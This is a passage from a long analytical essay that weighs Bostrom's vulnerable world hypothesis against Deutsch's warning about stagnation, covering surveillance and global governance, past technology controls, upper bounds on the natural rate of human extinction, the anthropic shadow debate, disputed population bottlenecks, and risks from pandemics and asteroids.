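The risk from the four types also builds up differently over time. Type 0 is a transition risk, whereas type 1 is a state risk, because a new attacker could appear in any year until somebody finds a defense.

### Why Bostrom rejects a general halt

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: stopping invention, changing people's motives, strengthening preventive policing, and strengthening global governance. He thinks the first two can do only a little, although stopping invention is the obvious response if any of these dangers is real.

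Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. So although he is the best-known advocate of the fear of invention, he agrees with Deutsch that a civilization should not stop inventing for good. On his scale, a permanent halt would be worse than many of the disasters it was meant to prevent, since civilization might recover from losing 15 percent of its people.

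He does favor giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work. One is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also recommends differential technological development, but doesn't think it would be enough if attack remains easier than defense for a long time.

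Changing motives looks weak against type 1 for a mathematical reason. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take one, or ten, or ten thousand, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose the world halves its apocalyptic residual from 8,000 people to 4,000. This saves civilization only if the number required happens to lie between 4,000 and 8,000, which is a narrow slice of the possibilities. If the range starts at one attacker, the risk falls by the proportion

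log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. His own rough estimate is 5 or 10 percent. Persuasion would do more against type 2a, where only a handful of governments matter. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

He finds similar gaps in more specific measures. Secrecy doesn't stop other people from making the same discovery, and restrictions on materials fail if the materials are already widely available. Punishment doesn't deter someone willing to die. Greater caution could prevent a type-0 accident, but only if nobody less cautious gets the same technology afterward.

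### Policing and government on a global scale

That leaves policing and governance. To illustrate policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they come in. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and may talk to the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides names until an investigation needs them, and other people and machines watch the officers. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system could be used.

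He calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labor of mass surveillance, and that multiple American police departments have used systems meant to predict crime. Both his claim that the panopticon might soon be affordable and the worry that governments will abuse it look stronger now than they did in 2019.

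Policing inside countries can't address every vulnerability, because some come from governments themselves. The following table shows what Bostrom expects each kind of power to do.

| Vulnerability | Stronger policing within states | Stronger global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, such as easy nukes | Essential, because police must stop nearly every attack in advance | Makes reluctant states police their own territory |
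| Type 2a, such as a safe first strike | Little direct help, and possibly harmful if it makes states better at waging war | Essential, to disarm states and inspect them |
| Type 2b, such as worse global warming | Often unnecessary, because officials can punish polluters afterward | Stops states from leaving the costs to others |
| Type 0, such as a hidden accident | Little direct help | Can stop reckless states from going ahead after cautious ones have held back |

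If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that harbors pirates, even if the country refused because its constitution protects privacy.

He thinks that with both powers in place, people could safely keep developing science and technology even if the hypothesis is true. He argues that black balls are one reason to build such a system, but that other reasons may outweigh it, and he leaves open whether the world should do so. In the near term he recommends much milder steps, such as background checks for people who work in certain biology laboratories. Countries could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

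### Would control cause the stagnation it was meant to avoid?

The main objection is that a government with these powers would use them to preserve itself, which would mean stopping progress. New industries make new people rich, and those people then want political power. Merchants and manufacturers, for example, challenged the landowning families who had dominated feudal Europe for centuries. A world government that could ban a dangerous experiment could just as easily ban a new industry that threatened its allies, and justify both bans on grounds of safety. Unlike Deutsch's static societies, it would have no neighbors who might overtake it.

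Bostrom acknowledges much of this danger. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports this concern, arguing that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if there were no competing states and AI helped enforce it.

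Critics also object that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they could stop and economists have long explained the harm. A world government would face even larger lobbies. It might also develop terrible weapons to hold on to power, and so create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

This objection draws on the philosophy of Karl Popper, from whom Deutsch adopted the idea of a tradition of criticism. *Who Should Decide?* (2010) explains that in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper rejected Plato's question of who should rule. Because good and wise governments are hard to find, he wanted institutions that stop bad ones from doing too much damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this with his view of science, since he wanted free societies to have the critical spirit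 of scientists, who look for errors in order to correct them. By this standard, the panopticon is a problem even if its first officials are good, because citizens could hardly organize to remove bad ones later while wearing cameras that the officials controlled.

Surveillance might even create more people who want to destroy the world. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, named this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears that tighter policing would radicalize more people, which would lead governments to tighten it further. His main illustration is fictional, and he gives no estimate of how many people totalitarian rule radicalizes. The danger also looks small in the same rough model that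 makes persuasion look weak. If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000, the type-1 risk in that model would rise by only about 8 percent, and the surveillance might prevent far more than that.

The fear of permanent tyranny is harder to answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a world surveillance state would remove a 10 percent chance of devastation but add a 1 percent chance of a tyranny that never ends. It would do more expected harm than good if permanent tyranny is more than ten times as bad as devastation, and anyone who cares about the long future might well think it is. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction, and the milder the disaster, the harder it is to justify a remedy that could ruin humanity's whole future.

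But this objection doesn't refute the hypothesis. If somebody published a recipe for easy nukes tomorrow, free societies would not stay free for long. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People who value open societies therefore have their own reason to want some protection in place beforehand.

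### Can the power stay narrow?

Bostrom replies that the hypothesis supports only a narrow kind of power. Police would need to stop acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, and a global authority would need to settle only those disputes that could devastate civilization. Neither would have to run the economy or tell people what to believe. He suggests surveillance that operates only if several independent groups agree, and that shows officials only the information they legitimately need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers a similar idea, in which AI systems do the monitoring and operators then wipe the systems' memories.

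Nielsen takes this possibility seriously, although he dislikes the panopticon. He points out that Apple has far more information about him than the East German Stasi secret police had about most citizens, yet serious abuse seems rare. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it protects ordinary freedoms while detecting catastrophic threats. Few people have tried to design one, because most surveillance has served the people in charge of it.

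But Apple has competitors, courts can punish it, and customers can buy a different phone. Nielsen himself thinks that surveillance systems would improve with outside oversight and competition, and nothing outside a world government could provide either. Bostrom also concedes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the controls on everyone else, and that the means need not be fully legitimate. People would have to add narrowness to the system and then defend it for generations, because taking black balls seriously doesn't by itself make the system narrow.

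The reply is convincing for dangers that people can already identify. A company that makes DNA can check its orders for the genes of known pathogens without monitoring people in their homes. A treaty can give inspectors access to uranium plants and nothing else.

### Can the world wait for a warning?

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to introduce harsh controls if governments waited until a black ball came into view. Throughout the Cold War, both sides could see the danger of nuclear war, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved more than $10 trillion, yet several decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Governments might be quicker to act against a worse threat, but he thinks it would be reckless to count on this.

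A new weapon could also spread much faster than the atomic bomb did. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and that a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or even hours to respond. A worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build, so it would have to exist already. He suggests building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which whoever controlled the system could switch on. Still, he thinks a system built carefully in calm times might be safer than one that frightened governments rushed to build in a crisis.

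Bostrom is right that waiting is also a gamble, but this reply undermines the previous one. A narrow system detects only what it has been programmed to recognize, and nobody can program it to recognize a weapon that has not been invented. To be ready within hours for an unknown danger, the system would need cameras and microphones almost everywhere, so that officials could start searching for a new pattern of behavior on the day they learned of it. Only rules, encryption and the restraint of officials would then keep it narrow. Bostrom can therefore have a narrow system for known dangers or a ready system for unknown ones, but it is much less clear that one system can be both.

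Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, much as strategy games show players a tree of inventions. This would give people more warning of "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, so that they could avoid developing them. He thinks Bostrom too readily treats invention as random. A good map would make narrow controls more useful, because officials would know what to watch for, but it could also guide anyone looking for a weapon.

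### What past controls did to invention

The history of nuclear weapons provides some evidence on whether control must bring stagnation. Since 1946 American law has treated all information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless officials declassify it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and would have done so a year or two later without them. Control of the materials has worked better than secrecy. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Physics did not stagnate under these controls, but nuclear power may have suffered. Ćirković blames its limited use on unwise political decisions in the 1970s and 1980s, though he gives no evidence that weapons controls were responsible.

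In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies tried to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption, but they failed. Encryption is a method that needs no rare material, so it resembles "easy nukes" more than uranium does. Scientists' attempts to hold back research on bird flu may have backfired, because the argument over whether to publish drew attention to the results.

The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful example. Under this treaty, governments phased out CFCs because these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to other chemicals, so people could keep using refrigerators. No government had to monitor its citizens constantly, and the treaty didn't give anyone general power over research. The treaty shows that states can cooperate to remove a type-2b danger without causing stagnation, at least when the harm is measurable and substitutes exist.

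These cases are evidence against the idea that any effective control leads to stagnation. They are much weaker evidence about type 1, because none of the controls had to work almost perfectly. The nuclear controls could still work with nine countries having bombs, and the ozone layer could recover even if a few factories broke the rules. A regime that had to prevent every failure would have to intrude much further into people's lives, and no government has ever run one on a global scale.

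Societies have sometimes made a dangerous technology tolerable without controlling everyone who uses it. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a 2026 essay in which Nielsen observes that people manage fire through building materials, detection and institutions such as the fire code, rather than by making matches safe. Almost anyone can buy matches, and a city can change its fire code if the rules turn out badly, as Popper would want. There may be no equivalent of a fireproof wall for a nuclear explosion. If a future weapon also has no such defense and anyone can make it, measures like the fire code won't help, and people would be left with the kind of policing that Bostrom describes.

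## How likely nature is to cause human extinction

To weigh Bostrom's black balls against Deutsch's warning, we also need to know how dangerous nature is to people who invent very little. We can work out an upper limit for this danger.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives an upper limit on the extinction rate from how long humans have already survived. The rate can't be calculated from past human extinctions, because there are none. Adding up the known hazards doesn't give a reliable upper limit either, because the list may be incomplete.

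### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

They assume that nature has the same chance *r* of wiping out humanity every year, which fits fossil data on how long many kinds of animals last. The chance of surviving *T* years is then e^(−rT). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans lived about 195,000 years ago, so *T* is roughly 200,000. One can then see which values of *r* make such a long survival improbable.

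If *r* were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been e^(−200,000/14,000), or about 0.0000006, which is less than one in a million. If *r* were 1 in 87,000, the exponent would be −2.3 and the chance about 10 percent, so humanity's survival would have been somewhat lucky but quite possible. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a near-certain ceiling on *r* and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one.

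The longer humans have survived, the lower the upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. A skull from Morocco, somewhat more primitive in shape, is about 315,000 years old. One can also count from the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, or from the origin of the genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 10 percent chance of surviving | Yearly rate that gives a one in a million chance |
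|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. A rate of 1 in 10 million would fit the record even better. The chance that the true rate is below a figure in the 10 percent column depends on what someone believed before looking at the record, so it isn't necessarily 90 percent. A person with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate might still expect one afterward.

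The calculation assumes a constant risk, but if the risk rose and fell over time, the same arithmetic would still limit its average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also ignore how larger populations, wider territory and better technology have probably made people safer since the Stone Age, which makes their upper limit more cautious.

Over a thousand years, an annual extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 gives a risk of about 1.1 percent, and a rate of 1 in 870,000 gives about 0.1 percent. So the record is consistent with Deutsch's "eventually" but is strong evidence against "soon", at least if destruction means extinction.

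### Other mammals and known disasters

If the ceiling were badly wrong, it would probably conflict with evidence about other animals and natural disasters. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a typical species. Other fossil estimates are several times lower. All of these rates are well below the ceilings based on our own species. The 1 in 560,000 rate is higher than the figure of 1 in 870,000, but humans should be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

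Natural disasters big enough to threaten everyone are rare. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers across strike about once every 6 million years. Lava floods on the scale that geologists link to mass extinctions occur about every 32 million years, dangerous supernovae every 100 million and dangerous gamma-ray bursts every 170 million. Even if every one of these events killed everyone, the combined risk of extinction would be only about 1 in 4.7 million a year.

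One recent estimate is that supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material happen about every 17,000 years. That rate is close to the loosest ceiling on the natural extinction rate and well above the others. But if the estimate is right, modern humans have already lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so a typical one can't be very likely to kill everybody.

The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions, including the five major ones, in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. This check is useful partly because it doesn't depend on how lucky our own ancestors were.

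### Could survivors be misled by their own survival?

Humanity's long survival might be only weak evidence that the world is safe, because if humanity had died out long ago, no one would be here to notice. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow", and argued in 2010 that it makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could kill everyone. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had gone further in 2005, arguing that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out even that a typical region of space loses all its life every thousand years.

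Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. They supposed that early humans had to reach a further step, such as language, writing or science, before anyone could study the record. They then recalculated the ceiling given that humans reached that step before dying out.

In the simplest version, the step happens by chance and is equally likely in any year. Even if it normally takes billions of years, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises to about 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because the few species that developed science in a very dangerous world would typically have done so early, before they died out. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, they would typically have taken about a thousand years or less, but humans have already existed for at least 200,000 years.

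The researchers got similar results when the step became more likely over time or consisted of several stages, unless they made it almost impossible for science to arrive early. In the extreme case, science always takes a fixed period to arrive, such as 200,000 years. Every species that studied its past would then find that it had survived for at least that long, however dangerous its world was, so on this calculation the record couldn't be used to estimate the risk of extinction.

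They consider this version implausible. With a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept some chance that science arrives early. The timing does seem to have been flexible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

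In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that even this small correction is a mistake. He imagines a human called Jack and a Martian called Jill, who both know the whole history of volcanic eruptions on Earth. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack can draw the same conclusion, because he has the same evidence and the fact that he is Jack and not Jill has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

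The anthropic shadow seemed real partly because of a calculation in the 2010 paper. Suppose each period has a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Survivors will then tend to find eruptions in only one period out of 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times what their record suggests. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but points out that such a dangerous world would hardly ever have survivors, which the survivors should also take into account.

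A little algebra shows how the two effects cancel out. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance that life survives one. The probability of a particular history of *n* periods, with *k* eruptions that life survived, is

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last factor doesn't depend on *p*, so it provides no evidence for one value of *p* over another. The rest is the formula for *k* heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Jack should therefore estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency he observes, just as he would estimate the coin's bias.

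Thomas finds a similar error in the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took as given that humans had survived long enough to do science, and tested only what the rest of the record added. But surviving that long is itself strong evidence that the extinction rate is low. When Thomas includes that evidence, the calculation gives the original upper limits on the extinction rate, even in the version where science takes a fixed time.

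His argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. He holds that they should match their beliefs to the known chances, without starting from an imaginary state in which they don't know who they are. Some rival views support the same conclusion. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds no shadow under the "self-indication assumption", by which one's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Another post, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, uses the "self-sampling assumption", by which people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who ever live. In its example, a dangerous world has a 1 percent chance of surviving the Cold War and a safer one has a 90 percent chance. Survivors who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should be only about 1.1 percent confident that they live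 in the dangerous one.

Thomas seems to be right, but this makes little difference here. Unless science needs a nearly fixed time to develop, either no correction is needed or the correction is less than a factor of two.

### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Humanity's survival so far limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could plausibly be, including from causes nobody has identified. Deutsch's argument relies heavily on the claim that nobody can list the problems ahead, but this estimate doesn't require a list. An unknown kind of solar outburst or an undiscovered microbe had the same 200,000 years to kill everyone as asteroids and volcanoes did. If some hidden process wiped out humanity once every 20,000 years on average, people would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving this long. An unknown danger could still be several times worse than all the known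 ones combined, because the upper limits from the survival record are well above the 1 in 4.7 million total for the listed disasters, but it couldn't plausibly be hundreds of times worse.

The people who survived all this were very slow to innovate. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, writes that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people". They did have inventions, and he told Harris that even earlier species had clothes, fire and weapons. But by his account, tools changed too slowly for people to have invented a remedy for each new danger in time. They more likely survived because they lived in scattered groups across varied country, and whatever killed one group usually missed another.

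This is a serious problem for Deutsch's argument as it applies to extinction. If new knowledge were the only protection against unforeseen dangers, our ancestors would have been very unlikely to survive for 200,000 years unless such dangers were rare.

The ceiling applies only to dangers that haven't grown, though, and a modern civilization that stopped inventing would still differ from earlier societies. The ceiling doesn't cover nuclear weapons, which are only about 80 years old. Nor does it fully cover a natural disease that would once have died out in a single valley but can now spread by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still get some information from the record in such cases. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made the danger at least 14 times greater under the loosest ceiling, or 870 times greater under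 the tightest. The record can't rule out even these large increases. The risk researcher Seth Baum argues more generally that the distant past is a poor guide to modern civilization, which could collapse in a disaster that foragers would have survived.

Extinction requires much more than collapse. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

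### Extinct relatives

Deutsch thinks our ancestors came much closer to disaster than their survival suggests. He told Patel that plagues which killed a third or half of the population could have killed 99 or 100 percent. He also said that a 10-kilometer asteroid would have wiped out the genus *Homo* at any time in the past 2 million years, whereas today it would just mean higher taxes. He is probably right that such an asteroid would have been fatal, but our ancestors didn't need much luck to avoid one. If 5-kilometer asteroids come only once every 6 million years, the chance of one in 2 million years was about 28 percent, and 10-kilometer asteroids are rarer.

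Even a low yearly risk of extinction would eventually wipe out nearly all species. Deep Dish's *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* says the Earth has killed off about 99.9 percent of them, including our closest cousins. A species with a one in a million chance of dying out each year has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5 million years, and life is nearly 4 billion years old.

Other human species' extinctions expose a weakness in the lowest upper bound on natural extinction risk, which is based on our genus surviving for 2 million years. For most of that time the genus contained several species, so it could survive the loss of one. Now only ours is left. The 2-million-year figure also follows the one lineage that survived and leaves out those that died out.

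An estimate of natural extinction risk is better if it also counts species that died out. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the wider group of human relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate was constant, those medians imply a yearly risk of between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million, which is roughly the same as the estimate from the survivors.

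Some of those extinctions may not count as natural here, because our ancestors probably helped to drive some hominin species extinct. A worldwide civilization would have no such competitor.

### Did our own ancestors nearly die out?

Deutsch's other evidence is a population bottleneck about 70,000 years ago. Some researchers attribute it to the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the largest eruption of the past 2 million years. Geneticists look for bottlenecks by estimating the "effective" population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals needed to explain the genetic diversity they find.

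The effective size did fall in this period, but by very different amounts across populations. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reconstructed it from 14 complete genomes. It fell to only 74 percent of its peak for the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa, but to 31 percent for the Yoruba of West Africa, 9 percent for Europeans and 8 percent for Asians. A disaster that nearly killed everyone should have sharply reduced all of these populations. The pattern fits better with small groups leaving Africa and founding the populations elsewhere. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* also places the sharpest contraction among non-Africans, after that migration.

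The Toba eruption looks less deadly than it once did. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa. Most great apes had no population bottleneck at the time. A short, severe famine followed by a quick recovery could still have escaped notice.

Geneticists have proposed that a much worse crash happened long before that. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Wangjie Hu and colleagues analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at that level for 117,000 years. The team put the earlier population at about 98,000, according to The New York Times (2023). They suspect that a changing climate, with long droughts in Africa, caused the crash, according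 to Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago*.

Hu's team used a program called FitCoal, which takes counts of how many genetic variants occur in one sampled genome, how many in two, and so on, and searches for the population history that best reproduces them. But very different histories can produce almost the same counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline that matched the counts from the severe crash almost exactly. When they ran FitCoal on it, the output wrongly showed a severe crash. Two other programs got the history roughly right.

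They also noticed that Hu's team had found the crash clearly in African populations but not in others. This is odd, because Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so the DNA of both should show the same earlier crash. *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with the crash fits the genetic data worse than one without it.

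The original team defends its finding in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found that it reliably detects the crash, while the program its critics used to construct their alternative history misses it. They add that fossils and ancient climate data fit the timing. These results are good evidence that FitCoal can detect a real crash, but the critics' main worry was that it also detects crashes that never happened.

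The fossil record does not clearly support the team's conclusion either. Chris Stringer, in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, says that if the climate had done severe damage around the world, he would expect a wider gap in the record. A smaller decline is easier to believe. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* gave an earlier genetic estimate of a tenfold fall to about 10,000 breeding individuals roughly 980,000 years ago.

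Even if both crashes happened, they would not break the survival record, because a near miss is still a survival. They could suggest that the true rate is close to the ceiling. Suppose that nature brought our ancestors to the brink twice in 2 million years, and that each time there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would die. The yearly risk would be

2 × 0.9 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.1 million

Two events are too few to estimate a frequency precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher. If it were four times higher, the risk would be about 1 in 280,000. That is above the tightest ceiling, which was already the least reliable, but still less than a third of 1 in 87,000.

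## Natural disasters short of extinction, and what a halted civilization could do about them

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) examines six natural hazards, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In it, Baum warns that the distant past is a poor guide to the risk of collapse. Foragers in scattered bands did not depend on long supply chains for food, fuel and medicine, the way most people do today.

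The calculation that put a ceiling on the risk of extinction gives a much weaker limit for collapse. Civilization is about 10,000 years old. Even if the chance of a worldwide collapse had been 1 in 4,300 each year, civilization would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. People have had electric power networks for only about 150 years, so for a civilization that depends on them, the same calculation gives a yearly chance of 1 in 65. These records are too short to rule out such high risks, but they don't show that collapse is likely.

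How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be. Baum gives collapse a weight, *w*, equal to its long-term harm divided by that of extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, *w* is close to zero and the reassuring record on extinction is most of what we need to know. If they might never recover, *w* could be large. Baum doesn't estimate *w* and says few researchers have tried.

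### What history suggests about the frequency of disasters

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 17 events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade. Eight were famines, five were epidemics and four were wars. Eleven happened after 1500, about one every 50 years.

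Steinhardt also noticed that among these events, a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. That gives a 0.2 percent chance per year of losing 10 percent of humanity. This figure comes from a fitted curve, since nothing after 1500 has killed that large a share. The only two events on his list that did were the Black Death, which killed about 27 percent of humanity, and the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed about 15 percent, though historians still dispute the Justinian toll.

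Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population. On Steinhardt's curve, a disaster of that size would occur about once every 750 years. If we instead count the Black Death as the one clear case in 2,000 years, the rate is 1 in 2,000 a year. Even this lower rate is more than 40 times the likely ceiling on natural extinction, 1 in 87,000 a year. So natural devastation would do more expected harm than natural extinction if one such disaster is more than about 2 percent as bad as extinction.

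The curve includes wars, so it overstates the natural part of the risk. Of the 11 events since 1500, two were the world wars, three were epidemics and six were famines. Counting only the epidemics, the risk of losing 1 percent of humanity is about 0.6 percent a year, and adding the famines raises it to 1.7 percent. But famines are hard to classify as natural or man-made, because drought or flooding usually started them and governments often made them much worse. In Bengal in 1770, for example, the East India Company kept collecting taxes while its subjects starved. Two of the three epidemics struck Mexico during and after the Spanish conquest. Even the Black Death may have had several causes, because climate change probably drove infected rodents toward towns, and famine had already weakened many Europeans.

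No eruption, earthquake or asteroid is among the 17 events. Steinhardt's longer list of 85 disasters that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity includes only three natural disasters of this sort. Two thousand years is too short to include the rarest events, but long enough to show that disease and hunger have been much more dangerous than sudden physical destruction.

The count has been unusually low since about 1960. Steinhardt thinks that better food production and storage have probably reduced famine, and he hopes the improvement will last. A civilization that stopped inventing could keep its granaries and fertilizer plants, so it might keep much of this protection.

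### Pandemics

Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1 percent of humanity has a 1.6 percent chance of starting in any year. Covid-19 killed more than that share. The 1918 influenza killed about 2.2 percent, by Steinhardt's figures, so a pandemic would have to be about seven times as deadly as that one to reach Bostrom's threshold. The Black Death shows that a natural disease can kill that large a share of humanity.

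Air travel and dense cities now help infections spread, but common antibiotics cure plague, the deadliest disease in Steinhardt's table, if patients get them early. A halted civilization could therefore treat it, at least while the drugs kept working. A pandemic could also cause devastation without killing 15 percent of people. Baum suggests that it could keep so many workers at home that food supplies failed, or leave many survivors with lasting brain damage.

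Existing defences include isolation, masks, ventilation and laboratories that can read a new virus's genes within days. Vaccines are a harder case because a very strict freeze would forbid even adapting an existing method to a new virus. In 2020, manufacturers had the first Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year, partly because the mRNA method lets them put the genetic instructions for a new virus's protein into a product they otherwise know how to make. A more sensible freeze would treat that change as routine, like the yearly update of the influenza vaccine.

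But routine work can't control some pathogens. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, and after four decades of trying they still had no vaccine, although they had discovered new drugs that keep patients alive. If a virus as hard to vaccinate against as HIV spread through the air, a civilization that had frozen its medical research could only try to keep people apart, perhaps permanently.

### Asteroids and comets

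An asteroid 140 meters across can devastate a region. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one hits the Earth about every 11,000 years. The study simulated five million asteroids and comets for 150 years each, found that three hit the Earth, and scaled the result to the number of real objects. With only three hits, the estimate is rough, and two other recent calculations give one impact every 25,000 years. Many such impacts would kill few people or nobody, because most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land.

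Reaching Bostrom's threshold would probably take a much larger object. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates that objects more than 1 kilometer across could cause a global catastrophe, and that one hits Earth every 100,000 to 1 million years. The dust and soot could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody knows how many people would starve, and Nugent and colleagues stress that models of these effects are very uncertain because researchers have so little to test them against.

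The main defence against asteroids is a catalog of their orbits. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and calculated that it will miss the Earth, it no longer adds to the risk of a surprise impact. Estimates of the share of kilometer-sized asteroids found so far range from 88 percent, in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), to more than 95 percent. If the known ones are all safe for now, the search has cut the risk from a surprise impact by a factor of between 8 and 20, to between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 20 million a year, without anyone having to deflect an asteroid.

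Astronomers know much less about the smaller asteroids. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) reports that 38 percent of those above 140 meters have been found. Congress told NASA to find 90 percent by 2020, and The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that this would take another 30 years at the current rate. New instruments should shorten the wait. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that a ten-year survey by the Rubin Observatory in Chile will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes. NASA also plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, no earlier than September 2027. It will detect the heat of asteroids that are as dark as charcoal or hidden from ground telescopes by the Sun's glare, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes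 Shape* (2026). None of this requires new discoveries in physics, but a government has to keep paying for it.

The warning system has had one serious rehearsal. In February 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1 percent. The Space Review reported that further observations ruled out the collision within days, but NASA and other agencies had already begun following their prepared procedures.

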